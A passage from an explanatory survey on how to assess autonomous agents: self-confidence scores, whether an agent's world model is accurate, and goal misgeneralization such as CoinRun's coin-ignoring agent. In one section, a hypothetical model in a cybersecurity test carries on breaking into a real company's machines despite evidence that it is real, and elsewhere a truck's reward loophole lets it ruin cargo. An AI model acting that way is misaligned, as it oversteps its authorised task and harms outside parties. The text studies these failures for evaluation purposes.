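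The group also ran an optimal policy 1,000 times on each of three other road networks. The score was −1 where capture was unavoidable, higher but still negative where the truck had few routes to the goal, and positive where it had several escape routes. The software and rewards were the same throughout, so the differences came from the task. A score for each map is more useful to a dispatcher than an average over all maps, because she has to decide about one delivery on one map.

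The simulations also exposed a problem with using total reward as the outcome. A truck that dodges the gang for 20 steps without arriving loses 2,000 points, more than the 1,500 it would have lost if the gang had caught it after five steps. The score therefore reflects how quickly the truck can arrive and gives little credit for avoiding the gang. The penalty for each step even makes the optimal policy riskier. Changing the rewards would not be a simple fix, because it would also change what the standard of zero points means.

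### Ranking outcomes instead of adding points

An evaluator can avoid reward points by sorting the possible outcomes into classes and ranking them from worst to best. The same group calls this generalized outcome assessment. The evaluator chooses the lowest acceptable class as her standard. A run in that class counts 1 towards U, a run one class higher counts 2, and so on. A run below the standard counts 1 towards L for each class it falls short. The lowest acceptable class counts towards U because otherwise an agent that always just met the standard would get no credit.

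Here is an invented example for the truck, with a late arrival as the lowest acceptable outcome.

| Rank | Outcome | Share of runs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Arrives on time | 50% | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to U |
| 3 | Arrives late | 30% | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 to U |
| 2 | Turns back with its cargo | 10% | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 to L |
| 1 | Loses its cargo to the gang | 10% | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to L |

U is 1.3 and L is 0.3, so the score is 1.0/1.6, or about 0.63. The dispatcher only had to say that a robbery is worse than turning back, not how many points to deduct for it. She could also combine speed, safety and cargo in one list.

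Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of score on a simulated surveillance drone in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The drone used a neural network to learn how its world behaved, then simulated possible flights with the learned model, so the method does not depend on a designer writing the transition model by hand. Conlon and colleagues describe the ranked score as the more intuitive. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, the ranked score also reflected changes in an uncrewed aircraft's ability to achieve the critical outcomes of a mission with several targets.

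The ranks bring back some of the arbitrariness, however, because the formula treats every step between neighbouring classes as equal. In the truck example, it counts a robbery as twice as bad as turning back. Suppose the dispatcher adds a class for breakdowns between those two, and the truck never breaks down. A robbery is now three classes below the standard instead of two, so L rises to 0.4 and the score drops from 0.63 to 0.53, although the truck behaves as before. An evaluator can therefore compare scores only between agents judged with the same list of classes.

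The remaining extension is to calculate a separate score for each outcome, such as delivery time and avoiding capture. A truck that dodges the gang but arrives late can then score well on avoiding capture and badly on delivery time. The evaluator is left to decide how much risk a faster delivery justifies. She gets a short list of numbers, which is harder to rank than a single number but loses less information.

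A separate score for damaged doughnuts could expose the truck that exploits a loophole by driving over broken paving. But the evaluator would have to calculate the score from real deliveries, because the truck's software simulates only the positions of the truck and the gang, not the condition of the doughnuts.

### A hopeless map or an unfinished plan?

Even a well-chosen score doesn't show why an agent is likely to fail. Israelsen and colleagues demonstrated this on the map with several escape routes, where the optimal policy had done well. They stopped the solver before it had converged and simulated the unfinished policy. Every run ended below zero points, so the score was −1.

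That prediction was correct, because a truck that followed this policy would fail. But the optimal policy had also scored −1 on the map where capture was unavoidable. The dispatcher would see the same score in both cases, even though she would need to send the truck with the optimal policy by another road and give the other truck more time to plan.

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) uses an analogy from sport to distinguish ability from prospects. A good athlete can be so far behind in a match that she has almost no chance of winning, so someone who knows only her prospects can't work out her ability. The outcome score measures an agent's prospects. For ability, the paper proposes a second indicator, solver quality, which compares the agent's planning with that of a stronger planner on the same task.

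The group chose to compare planners by the rewards their policies earn in simulation, because any policy produces rewards, whatever algorithm it came from. The values that planners assign to states are harder to compare, because a search that looks ahead from the present position evaluates only the states it might reach, while value iteration evaluates all of them. Counting the states each policy covers is also inadequate, since a policy can cover every state and still be bad.

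The stronger planner, called the trusted solver, might use the same kind of search with more time, memory or processing power. It does not have to be optimal, and for large problems it usually can't be. Not requiring an optimal solver makes the indicator practical, but matching the trusted solver proves little if that solver is poor.

### How the comparison works

The calculation uses the average (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of each planner's reward, with the subscripts a for the agent and t for the trusted solver. It has three parts.

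- The **direction** of the difference, which is positive if the agent earns more on average than the trusted solver, and negative if it earns less.
- The **overlap** of the two reward distributions, measured by the Hellinger distance H. This is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. For two normal distributions, H² = 1 − √(2σₐσₜ/(σₐ² + σₜ²)) × exp(−(μₐ − μₜ)²/(4(σₐ² + σₜ²))).
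- The **size** of the difference, f, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the whole range of rewards that the trusted solver earned across many training tasks.

The size of the difference matters because two distributions can be completely separate and still almost the same for practical purposes. If one planner always earns about 1 point and another about 2, H is close to 1, but the one-point difference is negligible on a task where rewards run from −1,000 to 1,000.

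These ingredients combine into q = ±√f × H, with the sign given by the direction. A final step turns q into a score between 0 and 2:

solver quality = 2 / (1 + e^(−5q))

A score of 1 means that the agent plans as well as the trusted solver, and higher scores mean better planning. Suppose the trusted solver averages 400 points and the agent 100, both with a standard deviation of 300, and rewards across the training tasks span 3,000 points. Then H is 0.34, f is 0.1, q is about −0.11 and the score is 0.74.

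The formulas above differ in two places from those in the 2025 preprint by Israelsen and colleagues, which contradict the behaviour its text describes. The preprint subtracts the agent's average from the trusted solver's, so a worse agent would get a higher score. It also divides q by 5 instead of multiplying it by 5. With the preprint's formulas, the agent in the example would score 1.01, which would rate it slightly better than a solver that earns 300 points more.

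In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues had the subtraction the right way round but already divided by 5 instead of multiplying. This must be a slip, because they state that the score levels off at around q = ±1. At q = 1, multiplying gives 1.99, close to the maximum of 2, while dividing gives only 1.10. Division also doesn't fit their worked examples. In one, an agent scores 0.667 when rewards span 5 points, but with division the two averages would have to be at least 60 points apart to produce that score. The errors therefore appear to be in the printed formulas and not in the calculations, but anyone who copies the formulas into a program will get misleading scores.

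The examples also show how much the score depends on the range of rewards. The agent scores 0.667 when rewards span 5 points but 0.002 when they span 0.05, even though the two planners and their results are the same. Whoever picks the training tasks therefore helps decide whether a planner looks slightly weak or useless. The use of the square root of f is also a matter of judgement. In 2018 the group explained that it gives results that "make sense" and suggested looking for a better exponent through user studies.

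A more basic limitation is that describing each planner by an average and a standard deviation treats its rewards as a single bell curve, yet the truck's rewards had two peaks. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fit poorly but found that it often works well enough. They also give a version that compares full histograms.

### Search depth and a substitute for the trusted solver

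By this score, a nine-move search is deep enough for a network of 13 intersections, but searches of similar depth fail on a network of 45, even though the solver ran ten times as many simulations per decision there. On the larger network, only the 22- and 28-move searches matched the 25-move reference, and the one-move search scored 0.83.

The outcome score lacks this kind of information. A designer who had tested the nine-move search only on the small network would have had good reason to trust it. If it then scored low on the large network, she could not have known from the score whether the map or the search was at fault. Comparing the search with a deeper one on the same map shows that the fault is in the search.

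The group ran both solvers in these experiments, but a truck on the road wouldn't have time to run the trusted one. If it did, it would simply follow that solver's policy. The group therefore trained a surrogate, a model that predicts the trusted solver's performance without running the solver. The idea comes from computer science research on predicting an algorithm's running time from features of the problem. Before deployment, the trusted solver plans deliveries on many road networks, and two small neural networks learn to predict the average and spread of its rewards. On a new map, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the results with this prediction.

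The group generated 500 random networks of 8 to 35 intersections and kept 341. They dropped the rest because the roads were too dense for a person to follow, or because the truck started right next to its destination or the gang.

Using the surrogate, they compared shallow searches with an eight-move reference on the small network, varying how reliably the truck reached the intersection it aimed for. When it did so 75 per cent of the time, a three-move search was slightly worse than the reference and a one-move search much worse. At 25 per cent, the three-move search was slightly better than the reference and the one-move search only moderately worse. This makes sense if planning far ahead helps less when the truck rarely reaches its intended intersection.

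The surrogate is crude, though, because its only inputs are the number of intersections and the probability that the truck moves as intended. It therefore makes the same prediction for a truck two streets from its goal as for a truck with the gang in between, if the two networks are the same size and the trucks equally reliable. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the starting positions and the layout of the roads probably matter too. As long as the surrogate ignores them, a truck with an unlucky starting point will earn less than predicted, and its solver will get a lower score because the task was hard, even though solver quality was meant to separate the solver's performance from the task's difficulty. The 45-intersection network is also larger than any in the training set, so the surrogate would have to extrapolate to make a prediction for it.

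In one broader check, the researchers plotted both scores for all 341 networks, along with the result of a single delivery on each. Successful deliveries were more common where both scores were high, and a few lucky successes appeared where both were low. The researchers made this plot after settling the formulas, so they could not have tuned the scores to fit it. But the trusted solver planned these deliveries, so the plot provides little evidence that the solver-quality score can identify a bad planner.

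### Judging planning by its results

Solver quality is calculated only from rewards, although it is meant to show how an agent works as well as what it achieves. The calculation leaves out which moves the search considered and why it rejected them. Two planners with the same distribution of rewards therefore get the same score, however differently they reason.

The score can still identify a cause because it comes from a controlled comparison. Only the solver changes, while the map, transition model and reward function stay the same, so any difference in results beyond chance must come from the solver. Repairing the motorcycles or allowing unlimited computing time distinguished the four trucks in the same way.

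For the same reason, the comparison cannot reveal a fault that both planners share. If the real gang does not move as the transition model predicts, both planners plan for the wrong gang. If the reward function ignores the condition of the doughnuts, both will drive over the broken paving, and the agent can score a perfect 1 while ruining all its cargo. Israelsen and Ahmed acknowledge that they developed both scores assuming that the model describes the task perfectly and that the software represents exactly what the user wants.

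The scores also require predictions of the full range of outcomes. These are easy to simulate for an agent that plans with a model, but much harder to obtain for an agent that learned its policy by trial and error without building one. An evaluator can instead calculate the outcome score from real runs, though these take time and some doughnuts may be stolen. She can separately check whether the simulated outcomes match the real ones with the Brier score.

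Israelsen and colleagues have not settled on a way to combine their five factors into one number. They suggest reporting the factors side by side or using the worst one as the summary. Averaging would be risky because a truck with an excellent solver and a badly wrong model would look moderately competent. Its outcome score may be close to 1, but the dispatcher has no reason to believe that score until someone has tested the model.

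## How can one test whether an agent's model of the world is right?

The truck's software contains an explicit model of the world, with a probability for each move the truck or the gang might make. An evaluator can read these probabilities and compare them with what happens on the road. An agent that learned by trial and error, or one built on a language model, usually has no explicit model. Any model it has is implicit in the weights of a network, so the evaluator has to infer it from the agent's behaviour or from the activity inside the network.

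### Comparing predictions with logs

The usual check on an explicit model is a goodness-of-fit test, which shows whether recorded events differ from the predictions by more than chance would explain. Suppose the model gives the truck a 70 per cent chance of reaching its intended intersection, and the log contains 200 attempts. The model predicts 140 arrivals and 60 misses, but the truck arrived 120 times and missed 80 times. The chi-squared statistic is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the predicted count. Here it is 20²/140 + 20²/60, or about 9.5. If the model were correct, a figure that large would occur about once in 500 such logs, so the evaluator should distrust the model.

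The same test on the gang's moves would have shown that the truck was lucky. The transition model predicts that the gang roams the roads, and a week of logs in which it stays put contradicts that prediction. The evaluator can find this error without having thought of broken motorcycles beforehand.

The main drawback is that the test needs existing logs, so nobody can run it for a new city before the truck has driven there. Even a long log covers only the situations that past drives reached. A log can also go out of date when the agent changes its habits. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports on a model that stayed fixed while its agent kept learning to play ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments. The share of the game's responses that the model predicted exactly fell from 81 to 68 per cent during training. A model that kept learning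 alongside its agent stayed between 84 and 86 per cent.

How much an error matters depends on where it falls. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes agents that plan with a world model written as a computer program, so its predictions can be checked exhaustively. In the Block environment, the researchers compared these predictions with the truth for all 423,360 reachable pairs of state and action. Agents with an exactly correct program solved 95 per cent of their episodes. The faulty programs all predicted that a gripper at the edge of its range would reappear on the other side, when it actually stopped at the edge. This mistake affected only a sixth of the pairs, but agents that planned with it received no reward in any episode.

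A model that predicts single steps accurately may still simulate many steps poorly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one-step accuracy of about 99 per cent for language models that predict structured text games. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, only about 61 per cent of 50-step simulations would be free of errors. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats one-step prediction and multi-step simulation as separate levels of ability. Its third level is for systems that revise their own model when the evidence contradicts it.

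### Reassessing after a surprise

A robot can also check its model while it works, without a log of earlier trips. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) proposed a robot that uses the ranked outcome score described earlier to calculate its chances before it sets out. It recalculates them only when its observations stop matching its predictions, because recalculating at every step would waste computing power whenever nothing had changed.

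The trigger is the surprise index, the total probability that the model gave to outcomes less likely than the one observed:

SI(e) = the sum of p(E) over every outcome E with p(E) < p(e)

Suppose the model predicts how many craters the robot will see at a certain step: none with 45 per cent probability, one with 30, two with 15, three with 7 and four with 3. If the robot sees two craters, the index is 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10. If it sees three, the index is 0.03, which is below the threshold of 0.05 that Conlon and colleagues used, so the robot reassesses. (The formula needs a correction for counts like these. If the model is certain of two craters and two appear, no other outcome has any probability, so the index is 0 and the robot reassesses for no reason. Including the observed outcome in the sum solves this, though three craters would then score 0.10 and no longer count as a surprise.)

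The whole method works like this:

1. Before the task, the robot simulates it from the starting state. This gives a range of predictions for each quantity of interest at each future step.
2. It stores the predictions, calculates its confidence from them and reports that to the operator.
3. At each step of the real task, it observes the same quantities and looks up the predictions for that step.
4. It calculates the surprise index for each quantity and takes the lowest.
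5. If the lowest index is at or below the threshold, it simulates the rest of the task from its present state, replaces the stored predictions and reports its new confidence. Otherwise it carries on.

Conlon and colleagues tested this in simulation, on a robot that delivered cargo to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and dust zones made its movements unreliable. It always headed for the goal it was most confident in, and it attempted 100 deliveries under each set of conditions. When the obstacles stayed where its map showed them, a single assessment at the start did as well as the event-triggered method, and both beat a random choice of goal. When the obstacles moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge, the event-triggered method delivered significantly more cargo than either alternative. In a second experiment, obstacles appeared or vanished at steps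 10 and 30, and the robot's confidence fell when they appeared and rose when they vanished.

In these results, the robot's map was outdated but its simulator otherwise matched the environment exactly, so the robot could correct the error by looking around. If the simulator had misrepresented how the robot moves, the alarm would still have gone off, but the robot would have used the same faulty simulator to recompute its confidence. The method updates the robot's estimate of its current situation but not the rules of its model, so it does not reach Chu and colleagues' third level.

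False alarms are common, but each requires only one extra simulation. With a correct model and a continuous quantity, the index drops below 0.05 in one check out of 20, so a robot that monitors two quantities for 50 steps can expect about five false alarms.

### Do taxi directions add up to a map?

An implicit model has no stored probabilities to check, so evaluators look for behaviour that fits a single, consistent picture of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with transformers, the kind of network behind language models, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained three networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips across Manhattan, without showing them a map. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with noise in the street lengths, and one from random routes. All three produced valid routes for at least 96 per cent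 of new trips, and nearly every turn they suggested was legal.

An agent's legal turns are only weak evidence that it has an accurate map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000 discs. A program that chose columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

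The group therefore added two stricter tests. In the compression test, two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. In the distinction test, routes that reach different places should allow different continuations, even if the difference appears only several turns later.

| Trained on | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, recall (1 is perfect) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
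|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The detours in the last column replace one in ten of the network's turns with another legal turn. With these detours, the two networks that had seen only efficient routes performed very badly. When the group drew the street map implied by the third network's directions, it contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct directions with random errors added at the same rate was much more sensible.

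*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), however, looked inside a network of the same size as Vafa and colleagues' third one, also trained on random wanderings, and found distinct patterns of activity for the intersections. Of these patterns, 99.4 per cent gave exactly the legal moves. From the network's activity during rides, the researchers could also work out where a legal move would lead in 89.2 per cent of cases, at intersections they had not used to develop the method. So the network had a good map, although its directions didn't always agree with one. The detour results support this, because Vafa and colleagues' third network still found valid routes 97 per cent of the time when random detours replaced half its turns. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance applies here too, since an evaluator who had only the reconstructed map would have underestimated the network.

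Other papers have changed the training or the test. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), networks that learned to predict several turns at once did better at compression on the taxi data. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searches for legal sequences of actions after which a network makes an illegal one. Finding one such sequence proves that the network's implicit model is wrong, but the model may still be wrong if the search finds none.

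### Newton's laws and Othello boards

A driver who really has a map can use it for something new, such as finding the nearest river. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate one way when the examples allow several.

To apply the probe to the board game Othello, the evaluator assigns each board position a 0 or a 1 at random, trains the network further on a few examples, and checks its answers for the rest, repeating this with many random assignments. Two games that reach the same board should get the same answer, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored no better on either measure than an untrained one. Networks trained to draw the board often drew a wrong one that allowed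 the same legal moves as the real one. They had apparently learned little about the board beyond what they needed to make legal moves.

The group also trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's formula multiplies the two masses and divides by the square of the distance. The search instead found a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems, such as the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass.

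Part of this test is harder than it looks. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so positions alone barely reveal it. The comparison model that did recover Newton's law was given the masses. Not having them might explain some of the other model's nonsensical results across many solar systems. It is a weaker explanation for the poor predictions in our own solar system, where the group supplied 1 per cent of the true forces as examples.

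Researchers have found the same gap in reinforcement-learning agents, some of which predict the future in a compressed, or latent, form. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) calls such a model faithful if compressing the present state and then predicting gives the same result as acting and then compressing the state that follows. It found that high reward did not guarantee faithfulness. *Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) adds a useful control for a pendulum task by requiring the model to predict better than a program that has only memorised past trajectories.

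### A quiz after the game

An evaluator can ask an agent built on a language model what it has learned about its surroundings. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Task2Quiz. An agent first completes tasks in a text game, such as fetching a key from the canteen, and then answers questions about the game's world.

The group generated 30 games with three to 20 rooms each. To give agents a reason to look around, they chose 224 tasks that together lead through every reachable room and involve every object. The 1,967 questions cover where things are, which rooms connect, which direction leads from one to another, which key fits which lock, and whether doors and boxes are open or locked. A program with access to the whole game marks the answers, so no person or language model has to judge them.

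The table gives the results in per cent for agents that kept their full history of play.

| Model | Tasks completed | All questions | Location | Connections | Direction | Keys | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 | 62.52 | 51.66 | 45.68 | 43.53 | 35.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 | 68.41 | 59.48 | 53.09 | 49.41 | 27.58 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 | 62.85 | 56.40 | 53.33 | 38.24 | 35.65 |
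| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 | 63.38 | 69.87 | 58.90 | 44.30 | 43.65 |

Qwen3-32B completed half as many tasks as GPT-5.1 but answered more questions correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor guide to what an agent understands.

The scoring makes this conclusion less secure. If an agent never entered the kitchen, it had no chance to learn that the apple is there, so the marking program changes the correct answer to "non-answerable". This is meant to be fair, but it also lets an agent that explored less earn more marks by admitting ignorance. An agent that never left its first room could answer "non-answerable" to almost everything and get nearly full marks.

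An invented example shows how this could reverse a ranking. A busy agent has seen the evidence for 80 of 100 questions. It answers 40 of those correctly and correctly says "non-answerable" to 10 of the other 20, so it scores 50. A less active agent has seen the evidence for only 30. It answers 12 of those correctly and correctly says "non-answerable" to 49 of the other 70, so it scores 61. The less active agent scores higher even though it knows only 12 facts about the game and the busy agent knows 40.

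Something similar may have helped Qwen3-32B. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues report that models often got credit for answering "non-answerable" to questions about connections and directions. Qwen3-32B had its largest leads over GPT-5.1 on those questions, at 18 and 13 percentage points, while its lead on location and keys was less than one point. A version of Qwen3-32B with an added memory system got the best quiz score of all, 60.29 per cent, but completed only 18.30 per cent of its tasks, the joint lowest figure in the study.

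The same effect could explain why GLM-4.6's quiz score held steady in larger games while its task success fell. An agent that gets stuck early sees fewer rooms, so "non-answerable" is the correct answer to more of its questions. A better comparison would report how much each agent explored and how well it answered the questions it had evidence for. An evaluator could also give every agent the same record of play before the quiz, to test what they learn from evidence separately from how well they look for it.

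### When success does prove a world model

Outcome measures have a much stronger defence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it learned. It assumes only that the agent succeeds often enough, in an environment of a certain kind:

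- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any one to any other. The probabilities of what follows each action never change, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent sees the complete state, and its policy involves no random choices.
- The agent accepts goals made of up to n steps in order, such as "reach the depot, then the bakery". It also accepts a choice between such sequences, where achieving either one counts.
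- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

An evaluator can then recover the probability P of any transition from the agent's policy, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.7 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 when goals have up to 10 steps and 0.07 when they have up to 100. This limit shrinks as goals get longer, even for agents that often fail.

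In the extraction procedure, a tester gives the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. Suppose the dispatcher can't read the truck's transition model and wants to know how often it reaches the intersection it aims for. She asks it to attempt the same turn 100 times and either succeed at most 50 times or succeed more than 50 times, and it signals its choice by first turning left or right. A competent truck picks the more likely alternative. She then repeats the question with 60, 70 and 80 in place of 50. If the truck switches sides at about 70, its policy implies a probability of about 0.7. She learns this from the truck's choices alone, without counting successes.

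Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the last assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, and showed that a narrower range of goals is enough.

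A typical benchmark falls far short of these conditions. The theorem gives no useful bound for single-step goals, such as a taxi route to one destination. For agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. A benchmark also reports an average over selected tasks, while the theorem needs a guarantee for each of the either-or goals used to estimate a transition's probability. The theorem also measures failure against the best possible agent, whose success rate nobody knows for a real city.

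Even when the conditions hold, the test can miss errors about rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in 1,000, the goals have 100 steps and the failure rate is 0.1, the permitted error is nearly five times the transition's probability. An agent could therefore pass without having learned what happens at a stopped school bus.

The theorem also does not establish whether the agent uses its model to plan. The evaluator has to know which goal the agent is pursuing, too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of a model and a goal, so behaviour can't reveal both without further assumptions.

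### Agents that don't use a good model

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better model of the world helps agents succeed, as it should if they fail because their own is poor. The agents ran on nine AI models that handle both images and text. Each agent could try out actions in an exact copy of its environment before acting for real, in tasks such as crossing a frozen lake or moving objects with a robot arm. Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

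Some models hardly used the simulator. GPT-5 consulted it in 21 per cent of cases, while Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in almost all and lost eight points. Forcing the agents to simulate first made the results even worse, and many got stuck planning repeatedly without making progress. Agents that ran more simulations also succeeded less often, though harder tasks may have caused both.

These are mostly models from 2025 or earlier, but newer work on computer-use agents agrees in part. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in which a model proposes three actions at each step and then judges which one to take. The group showed the judge real screenshots of what would follow each action, up to three steps ahead. This made almost no difference for agents that already had a tutorial for the task.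 With Qwen3.8-27B, success was 71.0 per cent without the screenshots and between 70.1 and 72.3 per cent with them. The screenshots did help agents without a tutorial. The main obstacle was the judge, which often failed to recognise progress or a finished task even when the screenshots showed it.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which is about information that a successful policy must contain, whereas the new experiments gave outside information to agents that often failed. Accurate models can still be useful. In the Block environment, where the agents planned with their programs, those with a correct model solved nearly every episode and those without one earned no reward. A model can help only if the agent plans well with it, which is why Israelsen and colleagues list model validity and solver quality as separate factors.

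*Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an accurate model alone doesn't guarantee good decisions, by constructing an agent with three actions, of which only the third earns a reward. The agent's model is correct except that it predicts a tiny reward for the first action. The agent follows an odd rule: if its model predicts any reward for the first action, it takes the second. It therefore loses the whole reward, however small the error is. No sensible designer would build this agent, but the example shows that an evaluator can't put an upper limit on the harm from a small error without knowing how the agent uses its model.

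When an agent and a separate world model work together, a failure may be hard to trace to either one. *Dual Exam* (2026) paired GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose the actions, with the video generator Seedance 2.5, which showed their results. The pair failed all 150 test cases. In one, the blue backpack the agent was packing turned into a smaller blue pouch, and the agent carried on. An automated audit found that the agent responded to only 9 per cent of such visible discrepancies within two actions. The researchers therefore tested the two separately, with agents in reliable environments and world models given fixed lists of actions.

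### Evidence that the test is real

An agent can also have the evidence it needs and fail to act on it when its actions have real consequences. Suppose a language model takes a cybersecurity test whose instructions tell it to break into a simulated network. A configuration error has connected the model to the internet, and it starts breaking into a company's computers. It finds signs that the company is real, such as customers' recent emails, but continues anyway.

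An evaluator could test whether an agent recognizes that a machine belongs to someone by planting clues in a sealed environment that contradict the agent's instructions, and checking whether it changes course. A success rate would not reveal a mistake about ownership, because breaking into systems is the task. A quiz about the network would not reveal it either, since a model could describe every machine correctly and still be wrong about whether one belonged to someone.

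A mistaken belief may not fully explain the model's behavior, since it might carry on even if it knew that the systems were real. To find out, an evaluator could run the same sealed test but tell the model outright that the systems are real. If the model stops, the mistaken belief was probably the cause, and if it carries on, the problem lies in its goals.

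## How can one test whether an agent has the right reward function or goal?

An agent can plan well with an accurate model and still do the wrong thing because it pursues a goal its user doesn't want. The designer may have written a poor reward function, like the one that lets the truck ruin its doughnuts. Or the reward function may be fine, but the agent learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training. Checking the reward function won't reveal the second fault, and watching the agent may not reveal either one until conditions change.

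### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The reward function correctly gave 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else, and the agent became good at the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

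The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same rewards and require the same actions on the training levels, so even a perfect success rate on those levels could not show which one the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal. They use "goal" to mean only the outcome that the agent's behaviour seems to optimise.

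Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and gave exact figures. Their agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels. A program that just kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and jumped up and down there indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. Without the simple program for comparison, an evaluator could easily have concluded that the agent had a weak preference for coins.

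Moving the coin rules out one goal but leaves others. For example, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end rather than simply to the right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Training also produces a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the learning of the policy. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these values. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and an evaluator who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

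Sometimes training doesn't determine which goal is right. The group trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. That is a mistake if the designer cared about shape but correct if she cared about colour, and nothing in the training levels distinguished the two goals.

More varied training helps. The agents pursued the coin much more often when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to train an agent to find it anywhere. Both remedies require the designer to suspect that the coin's position matters.

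An evaluator also needs to tell a wrong goal from a lost ability, since both lead to low rewards. Langosco and colleagues proposed using an agent's path to estimate the probability that it was pursuing some goal rather than following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent that walked reliably to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

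### Testing a reward by training on it

Few tasks have a reward function as simple as CoinRun's, so designers often have a program learn one from data, such as people's choices between pairs of attempts. The usual test of a learned reward function is to train a new agent on it and watch how the agent behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this test can make a good reward function look bad or a bad one look good.

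An agent's behavior alone doesn't show whether its reward function is right. Bad behavior may result from training that failed to find a good policy, and a wrong reward function can still produce good behavior. Suppose a dispatcher prefers depot A to depot B, and B to C, but her truck's learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. The truck passes a test when all three depots are open, because it goes to A. If A closes, it goes to C, the depot she likes least.

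The error can be large. In one of the group's experiments, two versions of a method that learns a reward function and a policy together produced policies that scored −5.4 and −5.1 in a maze, about as good as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. When the group trained new agents on the same two learned reward functions, they scored −27 and −31. The learned rewards were apparently reasonable along the paths the original policies took, but poor elsewhere.

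### How EPIC compares two reward functions

Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares reward functions directly, without training anything. Two reward functions can look very different and still favour the same policies, so EPIC first removes differences that cannot change which policy is best.

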